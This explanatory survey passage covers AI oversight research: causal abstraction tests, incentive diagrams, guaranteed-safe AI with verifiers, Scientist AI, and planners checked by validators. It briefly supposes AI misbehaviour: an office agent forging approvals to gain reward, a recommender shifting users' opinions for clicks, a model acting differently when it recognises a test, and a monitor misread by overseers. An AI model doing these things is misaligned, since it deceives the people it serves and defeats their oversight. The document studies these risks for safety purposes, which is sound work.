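Here b holds the original values and s holds those from the other input. The new values encode S = 9 and differ from the original values only along a.

DAS learns the direction because nobody knows it in advance. It starts with a random direction, makes swaps, compares the network's outputs with the causal model's predictions, and adjusts the direction to reduce the errors, while keeping the network fixed. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), researchers instead trained the network until the results of swaps matched the predictions of a causal model they had chosen. This is attractive for oversight, but somebody has to write the causal model first, and nobody can do that for most of what a large model does.

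### Scores on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods of finding such variables. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the causal model carries a one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

In November 2025 Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported results for two extensions of DAS that another team had submitted. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, at the best layer of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

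| Variable | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder | DAS | Better of the two extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 80 | 72 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 59 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 64 | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 73 | 65 | 91 | 94 |
| Carried one in addition | 58 | 55 | 65 | 65 |

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, break a network's internal values into many features without being told what to look for. On this benchmark, their features were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS did better, but it needs a person to propose the variable to look for, and an overseer may not know what to propose.

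Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores for the carry may be poor because these models do not carry a one at all, or because they store the carry in a form that no single set of directions captures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has since used causal abstraction to argue that Llama does use base-10 addition when it reasons about cyclic concepts, such as days of the week.

The benchmark also leaves out every example the model gets wrong, so its scores describe only how models reach right answers. An overseer would often want to know what happened when a model went wrong.

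A middling score can be misleading, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained a small network to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true. One location in the network seemed to hold the answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, they found that the location tracked only C. C alone gives the right answer whenever "A and B" is false, which is three-quarters of the time. An office agent might similarly be allowed to send a file if it is approved and current, or if it is already public. An overseer who monitored a location like this one would think it showed whether the agent considered the file safe to send, when it showed only whether the file was public.

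### How large the models are

The benchmark's models have between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, while the largest model in the studies discussed here has 405 billion. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examined how the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 keeps track of what characters in a story believe, then repeated the swaps on the 405-billion-parameter version. Both appeared to use the same mechanism. Each experiment on the larger model used only 80 examples, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test individual directions in it. Even if all 80 swaps in an experiment had worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7% at 95% confidence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistics for such claims that remain valid when researchers check results as they arrive and use them to choose further tests.

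Model size alone has not prevented researchers from using the method, but the tasks are still narrow. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applied DAS to sentence structure. Tracking where a character thinks an object is, or how a sentence is put together, is far simpler than deciding whether to get around a rule. The method also requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model unless the developer gives them access.

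### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises the strongest objection to causal abstraction. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping between the network and the causal model to be a simple direction. The paper proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs it.

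For example, suppose the three-number network adds y and z first and never computes x + y. As long as the values at L are different for every input, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input 1, 2, 3 from them, compute x + y itself, and output the 3 as if the network had stored it. When the researcher replaces the 3 with a 9, the mapping sets L to values that make the rest of the network output 12. Every swap then gives the predicted output, even though only the mapping computed x + y.

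The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of that layer's activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions approximately hold in real language models, though they acknowledge exceptions.

Their experiments suggest that the problem arises in practice as well as in theory. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". With a complex mapping, the swaps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Accuracy was also high for small trained models that could not do the task. A score of 100% from such a mapping is therefore not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

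Researchers have proposed several restrictions in response:

- **Allow only directions.** A rotation can't look up an input and compute a sum. In the experiments, accuracy with these simple mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in any other way, although small networks sometimes do.
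- **Test on new material.** When Sutter and colleagues tested the complex mapping on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. It had apparently memorised much of what it needed.
- **Limit or measure the mapping's complexity.** Researchers tried this with probes, for example by checking how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on the right trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

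Testing on new material seems the most convincing of these, because it doesn't depend on a theory about how networks store information. It isn't decisive, since some of the complex mappings did work on unseen examples of a familiar kind. A search restricted to directions will miss anything the model stores in another form, and an overseer might conclude that the information isn't there. Even simple mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

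The objection also affects the benchmark, since both newer methods in the table use non-linear steps. Arad and colleagues ask for more checks that these methods find variables the model really uses. The simpler method did about as well as the more complex one, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Diagrams of what an agent has reason to influence

Causal influence diagrams describe an agent's situation instead of its internal workings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used them to analyse incentives, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) refined the approach. Each is a causal diagram with three types of node: decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and other nodes for facts about the world. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides, and no arrows leave a utility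 node.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

```
original opinions   -> model of the user's opinions
original opinions   -> influenced opinions
model of opinions   -> POSTS (decision)
POSTS               -> influenced opinions
POSTS               -> CLICKS (utility)
influenced opinions -> CLICKS
```

The designers want to know whether the system has reason to change the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive as a reason to influence a variable in order to get utility. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Here a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the incentive is possible. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads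 to them from the decision, so the system cannot influence them.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive works:

| Post | Effect on the user | Chance of a click | Chance if opinions had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | More extreme opinions | 60% | 30% |
| Other | None | 40% | 40% |

A system that maximises clicks will choose the political post, only because the post influences the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The last column then determines the reward, so the system chooses the other post. The new diagram has no path from influenced opinions to the reward, so the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. The redesign works only if the predictions reflect the user's original preferences and exclude the effects of earlier posts.

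The same test applies to the office agent. Suppose its reward depends on whether the register shows an approval for each file it sends. If the agent can write to the register, a path runs from its decision through the register to the reward, and it may have reason to enter false approvals. Taking away its write access removes that path. But if the reward depended only on how fast files go out, the agent would have no reason to pay attention to approvals. Everitt and colleagues have a separate test for whether an agent has an incentive to respond to something, and mention that designers may want it to have one for its shutdown button.

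If there is no path, the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that the incentive could exist. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. It also ignores side effects, so the redesigned recommender might still make people's opinions more extreme by accident. As with the kidney stones, someone has to draw the diagram correctly, but this is often easier here because the designers chose the reward and know what the agent can observe.

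A more serious limitation is that the test assumes an agent that chooses optimally for the utility in the diagram. Training may produce an agent that pursues something else, and the diagram would not show this. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. It proposes building incentives into the software that runs an agent and measuring whether behaviour changes.

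Researchers have nonetheless found the diagrams useful for stating problems precisely. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists such work on deception, manipulation and reward tampering, in which an AI system alters its own reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. None of this analysis depends on the network's internal values, so it applies to models of any size. For oversight today, the diagrams are mainly a low-effort way to find bad reward designs before training.

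### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent may learn its own causal model, separate from the influence diagram its designers draw. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned such a model if it continues to make good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment. Its policy then contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment, however the agent was built or trained.

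Regret measures the quality of an agent's decisions as the difference between the utility the agent gets and the most it could have got. If regret is zero after every change, the reconstructed model is exact. If regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments, and invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose treatment A is right for patients with an infection, treatment B is right for everyone else, and both mistakes are equally bad. Researchers tell the agent that somebody has deliberately infected the patient with probability q and otherwise left things alone. As q increases, a perfect agent switches from B to A when infection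 becomes as likely as not. If it switches at q = 0.375, and p is the ordinary chance of infection, then

0.375 + (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5

so p is 0.2. The researchers then repeat the questions, adding that somebody has made every patient drink from a certain well. If the agent now switches at q = 0.167, the same calculation gives a p of 0.4, so the agent acts as if the water doubles the risk. If the well were merely popular in a district with more infections, making people drink from it would not change their risk, and a perfect agent would still switch at 0.375.

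The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well after every local change to every relevant variable, and after random mixtures of such changes. A local change sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others.
- The agent is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.
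- The agent's decision must not affect the facts that determine its utility. A diagnosis meets this condition, but most of what an office agent does would not.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, and the researchers must know the agent's utility function.

There are also exceptions for finely balanced environments, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Later work relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar result for agents that can reach many multi-step goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. Such an agent must have learned a world model, which can predict how actions change the world but doesn't always determine which variable causes which. *General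 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, although random behaviour makes the world model reconstructed from the agent less accurate.

Richens and Everitt hope people will be able to extract readable causal models from capable agents. The theorem gives this hope some support, but it doesn't show where in a network the causal model is, or that the network contains anything resembling a diagram. A huge table listing the best action for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. The reconstruction uses only the agent's behaviour, which must be known for a great many hypothetical changes to variables that people have already identified. Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with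 two hidden yes-or-no variables.

For a large language model, researchers would also have to trust that its answers match what it would do in real use. The infection example works because the agent chooses the treatment it would really give. A model that recognises a test might choose differently, and the reconstructed causal model would then be accurate only for its behaviour in tests.

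## 2023–2026: proposals to build safe AI around explicit models and proofs

Researchers cannot yet reliably extract a readable causal model from a capable agent. They could instead build one separately and let the agent act only after a program has checked the proposed action against the model. Since 2023, several groups have proposed such systems, drawing on causal modelling, formal verification and planning. Some want mathematical proof, while others would accept careful estimates of risk.

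### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett, make the most detailed proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures that an adversary later finds. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

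A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, and at what level of risk.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a policy π and a world model m, the specification defines a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if it is in a permitted range. The verifier can check the AI's outputs, so nobody has to understand the network inside the AI.

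Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can read | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people compare with known science | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard set of tests |
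| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
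| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

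They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. Gray Swan's cheating tests would be at about level 2, and a proof about the office's mail gate would reach level 9. The top level for world models is less useful than it sounds, because Reluplex's proofs about the aircraft networks reach it only by leaving out how aircraft move.

### Certifying one decision

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing 11 metres ahead. The specification requires that the car can always stop before the crossing. According to the world model, the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the car by 5 to 8 metres per second every second, depending on how wet the road is. At speed v and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

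0.2v + v² / 2a

| Speed the AI proposes | Distance on a dry road | Distance on a wet road | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | 8.3 m | 12.0 m | Rejected |
| 9 metres per second | 6.9 m | 9.9 m | Certified |

The world model gives only a range for the braking rate, not the probability of each value, so the verifier uses the worst case. The calculation is the certificate, and any other program can repeat it.

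If the road is icy, the world model is wrong and the certificate no longer guarantees safety. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so if the car measured a braking rate of 3, a simpler backup controller would take over and bring it to a safe state.

They also give a formula for how the safety guarantee weakens when the world model may be wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. One of their suggestions is to certify a system for a limited period, after which it must be recertified or shut down. This helps mainly if somebody corrects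 the model in the meantime.

### The claim that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their plan starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small program can check that proof, as with proof assistants. One such checker is only 300 lines of code.

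Tegmark and Omohundro propose that graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines operate only after checking a proof of safety. A terrorist trying to make and spread a virus would then be blocked at every stage. They expect that the powerful systems deployed this way will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code. The leading systems of late 2026 are still large neural networks. The plan also depends on all makers of powerful hardware following the same rules.

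Their argument that nothing else will work relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is right for a computer whose possible states the axioms describe completely, but not for the physical world. The theorem guarantees only that the violation happens in some imaginable world that fits the axioms. If the axioms for a vault leave out the hardness of steel, nobody can prove that the vault would withstand a butter knife, even though it would. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

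Tegmark and Omohundro also worked on the 2024 paper, but its claims are more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach may not be the only route to such guarantees, and they recommend pursuing it alongside testing and other methods.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem of controlling a powerful agent by building a powerful system that is not an agent. They argue that an AI would pose the dangers they fear only if it had intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions. Given a question and a possible answer, it would return the probability that the answer is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like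 one.

The system has two components. A world model proposes causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory counts in proportion to

P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

so theories count for more if they fit the data well and are short. Suppose two theories fit equally well, but one takes 10 bits to write down and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, 80% against 20%. If it puts the chance that an action does harm at 0.1%, and the longer theory puts it at 30%, the average is

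0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 6.1%

A system that relied only on the best theory would calculate 0.1% and might allow the action. A guardrail that used the average would block the action, because the average is above its 1% limit.

Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence rather than as truth. If an office agent reports that a partner approved a file, the system would consider possible explanations for the report, such as that the partner did approve the file or that the agent made the approval up.

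Many of these ideas are old. Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting theories by their length in 1964, and researchers had long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. The theories here are causal models made of logical statements, and users could keep asking for the reasons behind an answer, as doctors did with MYCIN. The main change is that neural networks would propose the theories, so nobody would have to interview experts to get them.

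Neural networks would also compute the probabilities, so the answers would be approximate. Bengio and colleagues expect them to become more accurate with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in specialised fields. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. A second copy of Scientist AI would have to screen such requests. As a guardrail, the system would need to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which is hard when agents improve quickly.

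### What governments and donors have funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams working on formal verification, sociotechnical integration and category theory, a branch of mathematics useful for combining models. ARIA describes the programme as open for funding.

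Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the figure as $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero is also developing products to sell.

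LawZero has published a formal argument that its predictor will not develop hidden goals. The argument depends on assumptions, and LawZero says it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents, which will need a separate safety argument.

The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 listed this kind of work among its research priorities, alongside research on assessing risks and on controlling systems after release, but did not rely on it.

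### Modelling people and bodies

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that this is infeasible for the threats people worry about most. He wrote that living things and societies are too complex to model precisely enough, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions well enough. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this, noting that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

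They reply that a model can be vague and still be correct. It can list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check the AI's action against each possibility. This keeps the proof sound but can make the system useless. If the model allows for a client who publishes every file they receive, the office agent can never send a client a confidential file.

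They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if AI can be that dangerous, accurate models must be possible. But attackers need less knowledge than defenders. A burglar only has to know about one unlocked window, while a proof that the house is secure must cover every window and door. The AI's model might also be in a form that people can't read.

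A better reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and writing those beliefs down lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is a good reason to build explicit models, but it doesn't show that the models will be accurate enough to support a proof of safety.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) accepts that explicit models are impractical in open-ended settings and suggests that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. The agent would keep measuring how well its model matches reality. In one example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that its model rates as safe only because the robot has never met a forklift there. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that existing methods for verifying agents as they learn either need strong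 assumptions or don't scale to large domains.

### Proofs that hold only in the model

A proof can be valid and still fail in practice, as CompCert's did when its description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove a general AI safe in advance, except for imaginary designs that need infeasible amounts of computation.

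The model behind a proof is probably more likely to fail because it omits something ordinary than because of new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. But they also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware and add sensors that make a device erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. This would stop more attacks, but the proof would still depend on a model of what an attacker can do to the device.

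### Defining harm

Proving that an AI does no harm requires a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one based on causal models. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an agent renews a client's insurance without mentioning a discount. On a scale from 0 to 1, the client's outcome rates 0.5 and would have rated 0.7 with the discount. If the default is 0.5, because clients normally pay full price, the agent did no harm. If the default is 0.6, because the firm has promised to look after clients' interests, the agent harmed the client. This definition of harm is precise, but someone has to choose the default, and a general assistant would need one for every situation it might face. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

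A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop correlating with it once an AI optimises for that measure. Specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. For example, engineers can require that a self-driving car not hit anything, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like on camera.

A specification can also use a neural network to recognise concepts that people can't define, but the guarantee is then only as good as the network. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots and other machines, cites a test of 13 AI detectors that judged whether a robot had done its task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Hand-written checks have faults too. In one analysis of failed robot trials,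 about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instructions or a check that contradicted them.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety, not just theirs, face the difficulty of formalising what an AI should do. That is largely true, but a proof depends more on the exact wording than a human rater's judgment does. Scientist AI would handle a vague rule by considering many interpretations and rejecting any action that is dangerous under even one sufficiently plausible interpretation. This is safer than trusting a single formula, but it would also block more harmless actions. Researchers have also begun to test how faithfully AI models turn people's rules into formal ones.

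### Narrow uses and general assistants

These objections matter much less for some uses than for others:

| Use | What the specification must say | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Computer login | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | The software and hardware |
| DNA machine with a list of banned sequences | It never makes anything on the list | The machine |
| DNA machine that refuses anything dangerous | It makes nothing that could help to cause disease | How molecules affect living things |
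| Self-driving car in set conditions | It follows the traffic rules and avoids collisions | The car, the weather and other road users |
| General assistant | It never gives harmful advice | Potentially anything in its users' lives |

The two DNA machines show how quickly the problem can grow. Engineers need no medical knowledge to prove that a machine never makes a listed sequence, but somebody could still design a new pathogen that isn't on the list. To prove that the machine would never make such a pathogen, engineers would need the model of biology that Dickson considers unattainable.

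Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with narrow targets such as secure logins and critical infrastructure, which would be valuable even if their larger plan failed. AI systems that write proofs are reducing the work such projects take. For a general assistant, people could realistically prove properties of the software around it, such as which files it can open and whether its messages must pass through a gate. They would still have to estimate the risk of bad advice, by testing the assistant or using something like Scientist AI.

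## 2022–2026: language models catch up with planners

In many proposals for guaranteed safety, an AI suggests an action and a separate program checks it against an explicit model. Planning researchers were already using language models this way because the plans these models wrote were usually wrong.

The main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of small planning tasks that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues first published in 2022. They asked language models for plans and checked the answers with a plan validator. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, PlanBench's tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, the best model they tried, had an average success rate of about 12%. When they replaced the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones, success rates fell almost to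 zero. A planner ignores what names mean, so the drop suggested that the models relied on familiar wording. Kambhampati and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*.

By 2025 this was becoming doubtful. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 older competition tasks. The best two solved 63.4%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two tasks.

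### The 360-task comparison

In a study first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues tested language models and planners on the same 360 tasks. The language models received each task in PDDL, the standard planning notation, with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked their plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

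| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
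| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from the sandwich and spanner tasks, which repeat the same few actions many times. On the other six domains together, the planner solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is also small, given that each task was attempted only once. Gemini solved four more delivery tasks with scrambled names than with real ones, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the results. The models have caught up with planners on this test but haven't clearly overtaken them.

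The scrambled tasks are the best evidence that Gemini does more than recall familiar text. They are not a perfect test, because Gemini's written reasoning often identified a domain from its structure alone. It recognised the blocks, floor tiles, boxes and deliveries, and never the other four domains. But scrambling cost it seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. (A model may also draw on something familiar without mentioning it.)

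The planners needed far less computing power. They ran with 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on the comparison, said in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice".

Results for newer models come from other kinds of tests. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles such as mazes and knots, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy ones, it scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. These puzzles also test spatial understanding, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on PDDL tasks.

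Smaller models are still much weaker. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. Their worked example comes from Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model.

### What the scores leave out

Gemini and the planners worked from the same PDDL files, so even the winning model relied on people to describe the actions explicitly. The comparison shows that a language model can replace the search for a plan, but not that it can work without this description, which the validator also needs.

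The validator matters more with a language model than with a planner. A planner that fails normally returns nothing, but a language model can return a convincing plan with a forbidden step in the middle. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and someone with only its answers could not easily have told which to trust. Checking a plan takes little compute, so this problem is easy to solve wherever a PDDL model exists.

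Recognising that a task has no solution is harder. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) made ten tasks impossible, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. Four models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, or about 9%. They almost never gave up on a task that had a solution. All four were old models, such as GPT-4o, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found GPT-5 more robust, but models generally detected contradictions in their instructions much more often than missing information.

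Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action was allowed and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging which situations could ever arise. This may not hold for the largest models, which Huang and colleagues didn't test.

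From 2017, planning researchers developed certificates that can prove that no plan exists in a given PDDL model. A language model that always recognised impossible tasks would still not provide such a proof, and none of the scores above measure the ability to produce anything similar.

An explicit model is also easy to amend. If the firm decides that only tax partners may approve tax files, someone can add a precondition to the "approve" action, and every later plan that passes the validator will satisfy it. Adding a sentence to a language model's instructions takes less skill, but the language model may not follow it. Language models can also draft the PDDL, though they often make mistakes.

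### A model proposes, a validator rejects

Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo framework combines a language model with outside checkers, which he and his colleagues call critics. In the office, it might handle an approved but out-of-date report like this:

1. The language model proposes to update the report and send it.
2. The validator rejects the plan, because updating the report cancels its approval.
3. The program adds this explanation to the prompt and asks again.
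4. The model proposes to update the report, get a partner's approval and send it. The validator accepts.

If every critic is sound, the system never releases a plan that breaks a rule the critics check, however bad the language model is. Sound critics don't guarantee completeness, though. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that the system can find a solution only if the model eventually proposes one.

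Repeated attempts can help a weak model a lot. If each proposal had an independent 12% chance of being valid, ten attempts would produce at least one valid plan 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may repeat its mistake, but the explanation that comes with each rejection should help.

A language model is a poor substitute for the validator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had agents carry out tasks step by step and ended an attempt as soon as the agent tried something its situation didn't allow. This happened in 67% of attempts at solvable tasks, and in 66% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action beforehand. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen, and the agents checked the current state before just 7% of their actions. A validator would have caught all of these errors, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would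 then have recovered.

### A model writes the heuristic

Language models can also improve the planner itself. A planner searches with a heuristic, an estimate of how many steps remain, and a heuristic made for one domain usually works better than a general one. Experts used to write domain-specific heuristics by hand, but a language model can now read the PDDL domain and some sample tasks and write the heuristic as a short program. The planner then runs it on new tasks without calling the model again.

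On Corrêa's online leaderboard, which covers the eight domains of the 360-task comparison, a simple Python planner using heuristics written by GPT-5 solved 450 of 720 tasks. It solved all 90 lift tasks but only 12 of the 90 floor-painting tasks. When GPT-5 wrote the plans itself, it solved 35 of 45 similar lift tasks.

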